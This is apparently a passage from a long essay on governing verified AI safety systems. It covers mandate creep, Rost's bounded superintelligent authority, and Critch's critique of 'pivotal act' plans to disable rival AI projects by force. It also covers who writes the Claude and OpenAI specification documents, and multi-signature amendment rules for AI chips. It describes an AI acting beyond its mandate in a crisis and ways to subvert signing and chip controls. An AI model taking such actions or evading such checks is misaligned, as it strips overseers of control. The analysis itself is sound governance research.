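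Adding tasks to a mandate can be justified. In Rwanda in 1994, peacekeepers had a narrow mandate to help carry out a peace agreement. When the genocide began, the UN Security Council cut the force from about 2,500 to 270. Protecting civilians became a standard peacekeeping task largely because of that failure and the massacre at Srebrenica a year later. A safety system could also face a choice about whether to go beyond its mandate if it detected a coming catastrophe that the mandate didn't cover.

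Other missions stayed narrow or ended. A UN force has watched the ceasefire line between Israel and Syria in the Golan Heights since 1974, and its core tasks have hardly changed. The two governments had agreed in detail where their armies could be, which left the peacekeepers little to interpret. Mali's government demanded in June 2023 that the UN stabilisation mission leave. The Security Council ended the mission's mandate later that month, and the troops had gone by the end of the year.

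The American and UN mandates became famous because they grew, so they cannot show how often mandates grow in general. They are better evidence of how mandates grow. Officials stretched the AUMF by reinterpreting it, which required no vote, while the Security Council voted to add tasks. Blocking one way of expanding a mandate would therefore give little protection if others stayed open.

### What a verified system would change

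A government lawyer can write a memo concluding that an old word in a law covers a new group, without changing the law's text. But to make "training run" cover more in the licence gate, somebody has to edit the specification, the world model or the instrument that measures the run. If the deployer publishes every version, outsiders can compare them and see what changed. That would be better than a secret list of enemies, although the deployer could still keep L secret.

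On the other hand, whoever writes a specification can revise it much faster than a legislature can revise a law. Congress took 23 years to repeal the 2002 authorisation. Revising a specification would also be slow if each new proof took years, but AI can now write some very long proofs in days. A deployer might amend the rule and have a valid certificate within a week, before most of the people affected had heard of the change.

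Mandates carried out by people also face limits that a verified system might avoid. Fighting each new enemy under the AUMF required soldiers, money and political support at home. Peacekeepers with 209 tasks neglect many of them, so adding more has limited effect, but a sufficiently capable AI might carry out all 209. Mali could expel the UN mission because it depended on Mali's consent, but a country might have no way to expel a system that controlled the world's supply of advanced chips.

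Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, examines a similar arrangement called bounded superintelligent authority. In this arrangement, an AI far more capable than any human institution has a limited job, such as monitoring existential risks or checking compliance with treaties. National and local governments keep every power they have not delegated. People can suspend, replace or dissolve the AI's role, and must periodically reauthorise it. Rost assumes that the AI at least tries to fulfil its mandate, and asks whether the limits would last.

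Rost describes three ways they might fail. Legislatures may see how well the AI does its first job and voluntarily give it others, until they have little left to decide. In a crisis, the AI may act beyond its mandate and succeed, which makes approval afterwards likely. And problems in areas such as finance, health and security overlap, which gives the AI a reason to extend its work from one to the next. Rost suggests a different remedy for each: a constitution that makes new delegations difficult, crisis rules agreed in advance, and an independent body to decide boundary disputes.

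Voluntary delegation is the most troubling of these for a verified system because it requires no misconduct. Suppose the licence gate works perfectly for five years, and a country that fears engineered viruses asks the deployer to control laboratory equipment in the same way. Its parliament approves, and the results are good. Other countries then ask for help dealing with cyberattacks and financial crashes. A voter might support every request and still not want the combined result. The usual test for moving a task to a higher authority is whether lower levels of government cannot do it as well. That test would not stop the expansion, because a superintelligent system could pass it for almost any task.

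Existing limits have sometimes held. Rost cites the Roman dictator Cincinnatus, who gave up his powers after sixteen days, and a proposed EU regulation on the right to strike. In 2012, twelve national parliaments, enough to trigger a formal review, objected that the EU was overreaching, and the European Commission withdrew the proposal. But the review procedure did not require the withdrawal, and the Commission attributed it to a lack of support among member governments, so ordinary politics helped the limit hold.

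Rost tests bounded superintelligent authority against six requirements and finds lasting failures on four. Better institutional design might fix the failures on scope limits and resilience. Those on legitimacy and freedom from domination would need new political theory, because existing theories assume that the governed can roughly follow what their governors are doing. Legislators who cannot follow a central bank's reasoning can still question its head or appoint a new one. These checks would weaken together under a superintelligent authority, because each depends on people being able to judge how well the authority performs.

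Formal verification lets overseers use a proof checker to confirm that a system meets its specification, even if the system is cleverer than they are. It is less help in deciding whether to extend the specification. A proof can establish that the laboratory controls would follow the new rule, but not that giving the system another job is wise, and the best forecast of the consequences may come from the system itself.

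Rost acknowledges the objection that a framework drawn from democratic theory was bound to rate a superintelligent ruler poorly. He replies that the same framework gives mixed results for existing institutions, and that central banks largely meet its standard for accountability. In any case, the argument about voluntary delegation depends much less on democratic theory, because it assumes only that a system performs well and that governments notice.

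### Fear before the system exists

The prospect of a stabilising mandate could do harm long before anyone uses the mandate. *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (Critch, 2022) criticises a plan that Critch had heard from dozens of people. Under this plan, the first group to build a safe and very powerful AI would use it to shut down all competing projects by force, perhaps by hacking them or sending tiny robots to destroy their hardware.

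Critch expects such a group to attract people willing to treat the rest of the world as an adversary, and expects other institutions to stop cooperating with it. As the group grew, its members would begin to suspect one another of disloyalty. Once it had the technology, it would feel pressure to act before anyone could stop it. Rival laboratories that learned of the plan would fear for their property and safety and take more risks to finish first. These effects could make a catastrophe more likely even if the group never carried out its plan.

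Critch accepts that powerful AI could cause extinction, and that some project will probably build an unsafe one if the world lets everyone continue. But the first group to succeed doesn't necessarily have to stop the others itself. Before it succeeds, it could show influential outsiders what its systems can do, and they could then help to regulate the technology. Critch even thinks humanity should develop ways to destroy dangerous hardware in an emergency, as long as AI companies aren't the ones planning to do it.

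Critics replied in the comments that "humanity should do X" is not a plan. One wrote that supporters of forceful action know about the UN but expect to fail if they ask it for help, so telling them that the job belongs to the UN gives them nothing to do. Another commenter suggested that the more political ability a group has, the less technical power it needs, and vice versa. Critch agreed that this view was better than treating the two approaches as alternatives.

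In a follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), Critch proposed spreading the work across many states and companies. Each might build part of an "AI immune system" that would secure the internet and use electromagnetic pulses to disable computers running rogue AI. This should frighten people less because the change would come piece by piece, with no single group in charge.

The researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had used "burn all GPUs" (destroying the chips that train AI) as an example of a sufficiently drastic act. He answered that the new proposal sounded milder only because it was vague, and asked who would monitor every computer in the world and what would happen to countries that refused. He wrote that he was at least being frank that such plans are scary when he talked about burning chips.

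Critch gives no cases to support his prediction of how people would react, but it fits what Patell and Guest say about rivals who fear a promise will not last. Yudkowsky's questions apply equally to the distributed version. Dividing the work among many institutions may reduce the fear that one of them will seize control, but it doesn't remove the need for coercion. It also makes it harder to say who is responsible when a mandate grows.

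Davidad tries to avoid Critch's objection by starting with a coalition. In an answer that Kolly and Segerie published, he argued that governments and companies would join more readily if they could see how the result would be governed. He also argued that the alternative for each of them was a race that might kill everyone, whoever won. He said the plan would need substantive provisions on who gets bargaining power, such as citizens' assemblies or elected representatives. A country outside the coalition would still have the fears Critch describes, and so might a member that doubted the rules would stay as written.

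Another exchange under *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* shows how hard it would be to reassure them. One reader asked how the immune system would tell a rogue AI from a human hacker or a government spy, and whether it would strike hardware in Russia or China after a false alarm. Another thought any detector capable of such judgments would need constant software updates, which would make it hackable. Even if no one hacks it, whoever issues the updates can change what counts as rogue.

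## Who writes and revises AI specifications today

Nobody yet runs a verified system that decides who may build AI, so nobody has had to choose who writes its specification. But researchers have begun to study how a society could settle on a specification, and AI companies already publish long documents describing how their models should behave. Both give some idea of who would write a safety specification and who could change it.

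The designers of verified systems hoped for broad participation. Dalrymple and colleagues favoured collective deliberation, and davidad's 2022 design included a bargaining solver to reconcile stakeholders' goals. However, neither proposal includes a way to choose the participants.

### ARIA's search for a procedure

In October 2024, ARIA (2024) offered two to six teams a total of £3.4 million to work on this gap for up to 18 months. This was about 6 percent of the Safeguarded AI programme's £59 million. The programme, which Ammann now directs, called for proposals from economists, lawyers and social scientists to produce mathematical theories, algorithms, strategic insights, or decision-making rules that an organisation could adopt in its bylaws.

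Ammann's programme chose six teams. Cullen O'Keefe, who wants the law to require AI agents to refuse illegal orders, leads one of them. The Meaning Alignment Institute is working on better formal models of society, and the Centre for Future Generations is studying ways to govern organisations that develop advanced AI. Researchers in Birmingham and at the German centre CISPA are looking for ways to verify an AI's safety without revealing private information. Aviv Ovadya of the AI & Democracy Foundation leads a project on writing specifications through deliberation. The computer scientist Markus Brill leads the sixth team, which studies how to combine many people's views on safety into one decision. By late 2026 Brill's team had published results directly relevant to how a society might choose a specification.

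### Which options a society should rule out

In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (September 2026), Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues ask which options a society should permit when its members disagree. An option could be a driving policy for autonomous cars or, in a safety specification, a limit on risk. Each person ranks the options and marks the ones they find acceptable. A rule then turns these answers into a list of permitted options, which may include every option or none. Someone else later chooses from the list.

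Dong and colleagues give three reasons for excluding an option: too few people accept it, it harms a minority disproportionately, or a clearly better option exists. A simple majority threshold addresses the first but can fail on the other two. It depends only on the number of objectors, so the result is the same whether they are a scattered group with mild doubts or a united one that considers the option nearly the worst available.

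To protect minorities, the researchers adapt a rule from the economist Hervé Moulin. Among n voters, a group S can block option c if every member finds c unacceptable and the following holds:

share of all options that everyone in S prefers to c > 1 − |S|/n

Here |S| is the number of people in the group. Suppose 100 people judge ten plans for running a power grid, and one plan concentrates the blackouts in a district where 30 of them live. The other 70 accept it, so it passes a majority vote. The 30 residents find it unacceptable and prefer all nine other plans. Those nine plans are nine tenths of the total, which is more than 1 − 0.3, so the residents can block it. If they had disagreed about which other plans were better, they might not have agreed on enough of them to block it.

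That condition also explains the rule's weakness. Ninety people might all reject an option but agree so little about the alternatives that no group of them can block it. Dong and colleagues therefore propose a variant, the Approval-Weighted Veto Core, which compares the size of the group with the number of people who accept the option:

|S| / (number who accept c) > 1 − share of all options that everyone in S prefers to c

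If the people who reject an option outnumber those who accept it, they can always block it. When S contains all of them, the left side is greater than one, and the right side can never exceed one. A small group gains only a little power. The table gives the approximate share of options that a united minority can block when everyone else accepts them.

| Minority's share of voters | First rule | Approval-weighted rule | First rule with everyone's veto doubled |
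|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 11% | 20% |
| 25% | 25% | 33% | 50% |
| 40% | 40% | 67% | 80% |

Doubling every veto would also ensure that permitted options have majority support, but it would let a quarter of the voters block half the options. To deal with the third reason for exclusion, the researchers add a filter based on head-to-head comparisons. If at least one option is acceptable to everyone, the filter removes every option that somebody rejects.

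Dong and colleagues tried the rules on 600 artificial elections and on four sets of real answers about political candidates, allocating donated kidneys, autonomous cars, and AI replies to ethical questions. In 50 of the 319 cases about AI replies, the majority threshold permitted a reply that a united minority could have blocked with less than its proportional share of power. In 52 cases, the first veto rule permitted a reply that fewer than half of the people accepted. It did worse on the political data, where the least popular candidate it permitted typically had the approval of 4 percent of voters. The approval-weighted rule avoided both failures in every dataset. The theorems already guaranteed much of this, so the experiments mainly show how often the simpler rules fail on real opinions.

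In more than half of the cases about AI replies, everyone accepted at least one reply. That is encouraging, but agreeing on one of four chatbot replies is much easier than agreeing on a limit on who may train large models.

The method takes the list of options as given, so whoever draws up the list can weaken a minority's veto. If someone adds ten absurd plans that everybody ranks last to the ten plans for the power grid, the 30 residents now prefer only nine of the 20 plans, or 45 percent, to the one that puts the blackouts in their district. Blocking that plan takes more than 70 percent under the first rule and more than 57 percent under the approval-weighted one, so they can no longer block it under either rule, although nobody's opinion of the original plans has changed.

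Dong and colleagues also assume that people answer truthfully, though a group that understood the formula might exaggerate its objections. The rules are practical for a finite list of options, but nobody has found an efficient way to compute the whole permitted set when options vary continuously, as limits on risk or computing power do.

### When no option satisfies everyone

A second paper from Brill's project, *Learning Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (Teh and Goldberg, November 2026), is about cases in which every option breaks somebody's requirements. It describes a hypothetical company with two versions of a chatbot. The cautious version gives harmful replies to 0.1 percent of risky prompts but refuses 15 percent of harmless requests. For the permissive version, the figures are 0.9 and 3 percent.

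The company can randomly assign each conversation to a version. If 55 percent go to the cautious one, the overall rates are 0.46 percent for harmful replies and 9.6 percent for refusals. That satisfies a safety team that allows up to 0.5 percent harmful replies and a customer who allows up to 10 percent refusals. Then a regulator limits harmful replies to 0.3 percent. The company must now send at least 75 percent of conversations to the cautious version, but sending more than about 58 percent would exceed the customer's limit on refusals.

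Teh and Goldberg measure how far a mixture lies beyond the boundary of what each party accepts, and choose the mixture that minimises

V = (average of distanceᵖ)^(1/p)

With p = 1, every mixture from 58 to 75 percent is equally good, because moving closer to the regulator's limit moves the mixture equally far from the customer's. With p = 2, the best mixture is halfway between those percentages, at about 67 percent. It misses both limits by the same distance, with harmful replies at about 0.37 percent and refusals at 11 percent.

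Somebody has to choose p, as with the exponent of a societal risk curve, and decide how much each party counts. If all parties count equally, the formula trades a regulator's legal limit against a customer's convenience, which few regulators would accept.

With this method, a party only has to say whether a proposed mixture is acceptable. It need not share its test data or put its limits into words, but its answers can still reveal those limits. In the chatbot example, a company could work out the customer's limit of about 58 percent as closely as it liked by proposing more mixtures. Teh and Goldberg also prove that, if every party clearly accepts at least one version, a random sample of parties is enough for a given accuracy, however many parties there are. This gives some mathematical support for consulting panels chosen by lot. So far they have tested the method only on artificial data.

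### The programme changed course

While these teams worked, ARIA moved away from the plan their procedures were meant to serve. Ammann's thesis of May 2026 turned the programme towards making society more resilient, as international consensus on verified gatekeepers looked less likely. According to the programme, rapid progress had also disproved one of its starting hypotheses, that high-risk AI might not become openly available.

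The change removed one likely user of the research. ARIA had planned to give £18 million to a non-profit that would develop the programme's AI under strong governance rules. In its 2024 call, ARIA mentioned that this organisation could adopt the new decision-making procedures in its bylaws. In November 2025, ARIA explained that it had stopped the selection because ordinary AI progress would probably supply most of the needed abilities. The procedures could still be useful elsewhere.

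ARIA had also planned a £1 million second phase of this research to evaluate how verified systems affect society, and expected to invite proposals around late 2026. On 3 December 2026, Ammann's programme was accepting proposals only for cybersecurity, and had by then committed £22 million to eight projects in that field. Its page recorded the cancellation of the £18 million project but no decision on the £1 million phase.

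Ammann's thesis keeps the original aim that specifications should be "defensibly close to what affected publics would endorse on reflection". The programme has funded research on how to meet that standard, but it has not set up a body that could write a specification on the public's behalf.

### The documents that guide Claude and ChatGPT

AI companies could not wait for this research, because they already had to decide how their models should behave. Anthropic sets out its intentions for Claude in a constitution, and OpenAI does the same for its models in the Model Spec. Both are written in ordinary language, and the companies use them in training. Neither is a formal safety specification, because neither contains a world model or a limit on the probability of harm that a verifier could check. Nobody has proved that any model meets either document.

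Amanda Askell and Joe Carlsmith led the writing of Anthropic's January 2026 constitution. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) also lists "several Claude models" as authors and acknowledges feedback from external reviewers. According to Mor, Abend and colleagues, in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, the constitution is 84 pages long, covers Anthropic's general-purpose models and is addressed mainly to Claude. Claude models have therefore helped write the text that shapes their successors, although people at Anthropic decide its final content.

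Anthropic published its first constitution in May 2023, added at least one principle in 2024 and replaced the whole text in 2026. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI ‘constitution’ for Claude* (2026) explains that Claude had struggled to apply the old guidelines to situations they did not cover. This problem resembles Hildebrandt's complaint that code fixes a rule's meaning in advance. Anthropic responded by explaining its reasons at length so that the model could use judgment. This makes the text more flexible but even harder to turn into something a verifier could check.

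Outsiders can read and criticise the constitution, and Anthropic invited some of them to review a draft, but no outside body has to approve changes. A writer for Lawfare who compared the document with the US Constitution suggested that its importance would depend partly on future amendments and on which outside groups might help shape it, both of which were still open.

According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), dozens of people have contributed text to the Model Spec, and any employee can comment or propose a change. A broad group from different departments approves the final version. OpenAI reports that staff often reach consensus once they write down the trade-offs precisely. This supports the view that exact wording helps people find and settle their disagreements, although employees of one company probably disagree less than the public does.

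OpenAI has revised the Model Spec several times since the first version in 2024, and its *Model Release Notes* list four revisions between September 2025 and August 2026. One added principles for AI agents that act in the world, another added a section on users under 18, and a third extended the guidance on self-harm to signs of delusion and mania. Some of these changes addressed problems that OpenAI had not foreseen in 2024, and a slow amendment procedure could have left users exposed to them for longer.

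Outsiders have more ways to respond to the Model Spec than to Anthropic's constitution. OpenAI invites comments, publishes a log of changes and says that many edits began with public feedback. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* also dedicated the Spec to the public domain, so anyone may copy and rewrite it. But a rewritten copy affects ChatGPT only if OpenAI adopts it.

The Model Spec ranks instructions by authority, with OpenAI's own rules at the top. Users and developers can override its default settings, such as tone, but not its hard rules, which mostly forbid serious harm. The hard rules also forbid a model from undermining the ranking. Anthropic similarly trains Claude not to undermine appropriate human oversight. Both policies make sense while nobody can be sure that a model's values are sound. But a model that follows its document will also help protect the company's power to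 rewrite it.

OpenAI's Model Spec also reflects the company's interests. One of the three goals in its introduction is to maintain OpenAI's "license to operate", which a public body writing the same document would have no reason to include. OpenAI says the introduction is not a direct instruction to the model but should help clarify ambiguous rules.

OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec. Training can lag behind a new version, instil the wrong behaviour or miss rare situations. The company tests for such gaps with a set of example scenarios. It treats trained behaviour that conflicts with the text as a serious bug and corrects either the behaviour or the text. Changing the text is reasonable if the rule was a mistake, but it also shows that an author can make a system comply by changing the rule. Whoever writes a verified system's specification could do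 the same.

### Asking the public

Both companies have asked members of the public what the rules should be. In 2023, Anthropic and a non-profit organisation, the Collective Intelligence Project, ran an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. About 1,000 Americans voted online on possible rules for a chatbot and suggested their own, casting 38,252 votes and contributing 1,127 statements. The researchers turned the statements with broad support into a "public constitution". About half of its ideas overlapped with those in the constitution Anthropic had written.

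They then trained one small model on each text. The models scored about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the one trained on the public's text showed less bias on a test of social stereotypes. So a company could let the public write the rules without making its model noticeably worse, at least for a small model of that time. The researchers still made many choices themselves, such as whom to invite, which statements to start with and how to merge similar suggestions.

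In 2024, Anthropic added one principle from this experiment, about respect for people with disabilities, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. The participants had no further role, and Anthropic did not need their consent when it replaced the whole constitution two years later.

OpenAI ran pilot studies with around 1,000 people and used some of what it learned in an early revision of the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a fuller process with about 1,000 people from 19 countries. A third were in the United States, and all had to be able to read English. Each participant ranked four possible replies to each of five to 20 prompts and explained each ranking, without reading the Model Spec.

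OpenAI then had an AI model rank the same replies according to the Model Spec. People agreed with this ranking about 80 percent of the time, and most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80 percent measures agreement with one model's reading of the Model Spec, which is not quite the same as agreement with the text. OpenAI had also trained that model on data about human preferences, so its ranking might have matched people's even where the text gave little guidance.

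OpenAI tried two methods of turning disagreements into proposals. In one, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes. In the other, an AI model drafted changes and kept those that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. The researcher noticed things the model missed, such as how people wanted a chatbot to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent, but could not have read the responses of a much larger group.

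OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally. It adopted some, deferred others and set some aside as impractical or contrary to its principles. The September 2025 revision included clearer wording on confidential instructions and several other improvements based on the public's answers. OpenAI did not ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant, and it listed this among the study's limitations.

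OpenAI had good reasons to keep some discretion. The participants judged one conversation at a time, so they had no reason to consider the effect of millions of people getting similar replies. A person might reasonably approve of one piece of tailored political writing and still oppose a rule that made mass manipulation easy. But participants could have considered that danger if OpenAI had explained it and given them time to discuss it. OpenAI says that more consequential changes need more deliberation.

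Researchers are also looking for ways to use AI to involve more people. Two projects from November 2026 are *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* and *AI-Voyager*, a system meant to help people contest and shape the rules that govern AI. Such software could make consultation much cheaper, but whoever builds it would have some influence over how people's views reach specification writers.

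### Changes to the text and control over it

These consultations led Anthropic to add a principle and OpenAI to clarify several passages, and the changes reached models that very large numbers of people used. But the consultations did not change who could amend the documents. Participants could not put a proposal to a binding vote, veto a later edit or require the company to consult them again.

The public also had the least influence over the rules most like a safety specification. OpenAI wrote that it would be less likely to adopt changes to rules with higher authority. The company itself can revise the top level of authority quickly. In October 2025, it added a section there about supporting users' ties to other people, about six weeks after the previous revision. This difference may be justified, since a hard rule may guard against dangers that a survey cannot reveal. But a specification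 for a system meant to prevent catastrophe would consist almost entirely of such rules, so a consultation run on the same terms would have little effect on it.

Defenders of the companies can answer that people can have influence without a vote. Because both documents are public, journalists and researchers can compare a company's conduct with its stated rules, and OpenAI argues that publishing rules constrains change because each change has to be explicit. Publication is better than secrecy, but it works best when readers can object effectively, for instance by moving to a competitor or asking a legislature to act. A customer who dislikes the Model Spec can use another chatbot, but a laboratory refused by the only licence gate could not apply elsewhere.

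Even if people outside the company fully controlled the text, the company would still make many decisions. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, divide AI development into stages and argue that affected people have a legitimate interest in all of them, including the choice of data, labels and training objective. They write that a small number of people now usually make these choices centrally. The first stage they list is deciding whether to build a system for a given purpose at all. Anthropic and OpenAI had already decided to build a chatbot when they asked the public how it should behave.

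## Amendment procedures and the risks of capture and deadlock

OpenAI and Anthropic can each rewrite their documents without anyone else's consent. The deployer of a licence gate could share that power by building the gate to accept a new limit T, a new list L or a new specification only when enough outside bodies have signed it. If few signatures are required, someone who wants to misuse the gate has to bribe, threaten or deceive only a few signatories, a danger political scientists call capture. Requiring more signatures makes this harder, but if the number is high, a few signatories can block a correction that everyone else considers urgent.

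Suppose there are nine signatories. An attacker who wants a harmful change has a 0.1 chance of capturing each one, and those who escape capture always refuse to sign. When somebody proposes a good change, each signatory supports it with probability 0.8, because honest people also make mistakes and disagree. If every signatory decides independently, the chance that at least k of them sign is

Pr(at least k sign) = sum over j from k to 9 of C(9, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)⁹⁻ʲ

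Here p is 0.1 for the harmful change and 0.8 for the good one, and C(9, j) is the number of ways to choose j of the nine signatories.

| Signatures required | Harmful change passes | Good change fails |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 0.09% | 2% |
| 7 of 9 | 0.0003% | 26% |
| 9 of 9 | 0.0000001% | 87% |

Requiring seven signatures instead of five makes the harmful change about 300 times less likely to pass and the good one 13 times more likely to fail. If attackers and reformers get one attempt each, the stricter rule is worth having only if a harmful change would do more than about 270 times as much damage as losing a good one. That may well be true of a change that gives one company a monopoly on powerful AI. It is less clear when T must be cut for the gate to keep blocking dangerous models, because failing to pass that amendment can also lead to catastrophe.

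### Signatories who fall together

The tiny percentages in the table hold only if the signatories act independently. Suppose instead that the nine signatories belong to three alliances of three, that the members of an alliance always sign together, and that an attacker has a 0.1 chance of capturing each alliance. The five-signature rule then needs two alliances and the seven-signature rule needs all three. Harmful changes pass more often than before, 2.8 percent of the time under the first rule and 0.1 percent under the second. Good changes also fail more often, about 10 percent of the time under the first rule and 49 percent under the second.

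Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider AI chips that enforce rules agreed between countries. A country's votes could be split among several independent representatives, but Aarne and Petrie expect governments to have an incentive to make their representatives vote together, so each country would probably still vote as a bloc.

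Using the same equipment can undermine a multiple-signature requirement as much as sharing a loyalty can. *Governable AI* (2025) describes a procedure that requires any M of N authorised people to sign a new set of rules. A signing program computes a short fingerprint of the rules, and a chip in the signer's USB key signs the fingerprint. If all nine signatories used the same compromised program, it could display harmless rules and send the chip the fingerprint of harmful ones. A 1 percent chance of such an attack would put the risk of a harmful change at 1 percent or more under every threshold, including unanimity, which is over 3,000 times the table's figure for seven signatures.

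A designer can try to restore independence by choosing signatories with different allies, funders and software. But signatories with little in common may also agree less often on good changes. If each one's probability of supporting a good change fell from 0.8 to 0.7, the seven-signature rule would block such a change 54 percent of the time.

### Who can change the threshold

Until 2000, school bonds in California needed the approval of two thirds of voters. But a simple majority of the state's voters could change that requirement, and in November 2000 they lowered it to 55 percent by passing Proposition 39. The measure won 53.4 percent of the vote, which would not have been enough to pass a school bond under either the old rule or the new one.

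The same thing could happen to the licence gate. If removing a laboratory from L takes seven signatures but editing the specification takes five, an attacker with five can first edit the specification so that removals also take five, then remove the laboratory. The seven-signature rule therefore protects the laboratory no better than a five-signature rule would.

Barberà and Jackson (2004), in *Choosing How to Choose*, asked which voting rules would survive if people could use them to vote on the rules themselves. They call a rule self-stable if, for every alternative, fewer people want to switch to it than the current rule requires to approve a change. In their model, people who expect to favour change more often than others prefer a low threshold, and more cautious people prefer a high one.

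If all voters are equally likely to favour change, simple majority is the only self-stable rule (apart from a tie-breaking variant when the number of voters is even). This holds even if they are all very unlikely to favour change. Whatever the eventual split, each voter is more likely to be on the larger side, and so wants that side to win.

In a more divided society there may be no self-stable rule at all. Barberà and Jackson give an example with five voters. Three each have a 50 percent chance of favouring a change and prefer a threshold of two votes. The fourth has a 37.5 percent chance and prefers three votes, and the fifth has a chance of about 19 percent and prefers four. If the threshold is three, the first three voters lower it to two. The other two then have enough votes to raise it back to three. Thresholds of one, four and five are not self-stable either, so this society could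 keep changing its voting rule indefinitely.

The remedy is to set one threshold for ordinary decisions and another for changing that threshold. Barberà and Jackson prove that a simple majority for ordinary decisions is always self-stable if only a unanimous vote can change it. The more familiar arrangement, a majority for laws and two thirds for changing the rule, is not self-stable in every society.

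Their result concerns which rules survive, and they expressly do not argue that those rules are better. A rule that favours a monopolist could be self-stable if the monopolist's allies had enough votes. The model also assumes that voters' preferences are independent, as the table of nine signatories did. Its useful lesson is about timing, because voters in the model can agree on a general rule only while they do not yet know which side they will be on. Once a particular laboratory has applied for a licence, its allies and rivals will judge any proposed threshold by whether it helps that laboratory.

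### Ease of amendment and the survival of constitutions

If a rule can be changed only by unanimous agreement, frustrated people may discard the whole system. National constitutions offer the largest body of evidence on this. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007) counts 792 new constitutional systems in independent states from 1789 to 2006. Governments had replaced 518 of them and suspended another 82, leaving 192 in force. The paper estimates that more than half of constitutions last less than twenty years. *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, a later book by the same researchers, puts the median lifespan at nineteen years, which is also the lifespan Jefferson recommended.

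Elkins and colleagues found that constitutions with flexible amendment procedures tend to last longer. In their explanation, a president or prime minister who finds a constitutional limit inconvenient, often during a war or another crisis, can obey the limit, amend it, or set the constitution aside. If amendment is easy, amending the limit becomes more attractive than setting the constitution aside.

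Amendment also preserves far more of the old text than replacement does. The researchers compared constitutions on 92 features and found a correlation of only 0.53 between a replacement and the constitution before it, compared with 0.98 between the earlier and later versions of a constitution amended during the year. A procedure that blocks every small change may therefore lead to a much larger one.

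The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014) reports that Ginsburg and Melton credited the survival of Norway's constitution for over 200 years to how easy it is to amend. Only 14 of about 900 national constitutions had lasted 100 years.

But the same two researchers later argued, according to *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?*, that "amendment culture" explains differences between countries better than the procedure itself does. They measured this culture by how often a country had amended its previous constitution. So a country might have a flexible constitution because its politicians are used to compromise, and the same habit might be why the constitution lasts. Scholars also disagree about which constitutions are hard to amend. One study of 39 countries ranked Belgium's as the most rigid, while another scholar's list of the most rigid constitutions left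 Belgium out.

It isn't always good for a constitution to last, either. Chile's 1980 constitution, which Augusto Pinochet commissioned to formalise his dictatorship, survived the return to democracy because politicians amended it heavily. The amendments offered a peaceful way out of dictatorship, but they also kept the dictator's text as the starting point. If easy amendment lets an ambitious leader stay within the constitution, it may do so by giving the leader some of the power that the constitution was meant to withhold.

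A constitution differs most from a verified system in how easily people can set its rules aside. A president can ignore a constitution if the army goes along, but nobody could ignore a gate that really controlled every advanced chip. A blocked amendment might therefore leave everyone stuck with a bad rule, or drive some people to build chips that the gate does not control.

### Rule updates on AI chips

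Aarne and Petrie have worked out a possible procedure for amending the rules that an AI chip enforces. ARIA commissioned their three reports on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, which would be AI chips with a second processor in a tamper-resistant case. The second processor could stop the chip from running a computation that breaks the current rules, such as a training run above a size limit.

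When an update arrives, the processor computes its fingerprint, counts the valid signatures from different authorised signers, and installs the update if there are at least k. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest requiring a large majority to replace the whole system and a smaller one to change a number within a set range. The licence gate, for example, might require five of the nine bodies to lower T by up to two thirds a year, to keep pace with better training methods, and seven to redefine "training run". An update could also change who may approve later updates. The processor checks only the signatures, so enough signers could use one ordinary-looking update to remove all the others.

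For agreements between states, Aarne and Petrie start with a stricter design, in which a few major powers or blocs must all sign every new rule. Smaller states might share one signature. This makes it hard for any group to use the chips against a rival, but it also lets the power least worried about a danger decide how strictly everyone guards against it. Agreement also takes longer with more signatories, which could matter a lot if AI is advancing quickly.

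The rules in this design lapse after a fixed period, perhaps three months, unless the signatories renew them. A single power could therefore threaten to shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign. To prevent that, Aarne and Petrie would let a majority extend the existing rules. Deadlock would then leave the old rules in place, which is safe only as long as they still work. A power that could extend the rules alone could also cheat by publicly signing a stricter version while secretly extending the looser one for use in a hidden data centre. Requiring a majority makes this harder, but with only three signatories, two could force concessions from the third.

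A more serious problem arises if one state discovers how to bypass the restrictions on its own chips. It can then use its veto, which usually protects weaker parties, to block the repair and stay free of the rules while everyone else obeys them. Aarne and Petrie think that even the possibility of being left so far behind could make such an agreement unacceptable to important states.

The alternative is to let k of the n votes pass a rule. Under a seven-of-nine rule, a state needs three votes to be sure of blocking a change. A state with fewer has reason to fear that the others will, for instance, slow down the type of chip it relies on. Major powers would probably insist on enough votes for a veto, which brings back the original difficulty. Aarne and Petrie note that states might accept fewer votes if they were unsure who would end up in the minority. The same uncertainty makes agreement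 possible in Barberà and Jackson's model.

Thresholds can also depend on the direction of a change. In one of Aarne and Petrie's examples, a chip needs a licence to keep running, but any one of several major states can sign it, so chips would stop only if all of those states refused. This works well for a power that governments might abuse, but poorly for stopping a dangerous training run, because a single careless or captured state could keep the run going.

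Another safeguard is to protect some things from any amendment. The first report in the series, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), describes a baseline set of rules that a chip could return to when its current rules lapse. Aarne and Petrie compare the baseline to a bill of rights because it could allow small computations whatever the signatories decided. They expect the baseline to be too difficult to implement in early versions of the technology. Forbidding unfair rules in general is even harder, because nobody knows how to precisely define a rule that "advantages or disadvantages particular states".

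A ratchet that only lets rules become more permissive would be much easier to build. Chip owners could decline any update they disliked, so nobody could impose new restrictions on them. But this is the wrong direction for the licence gate, because T could only rise.

### Cheap changes, costly changes and a record of both

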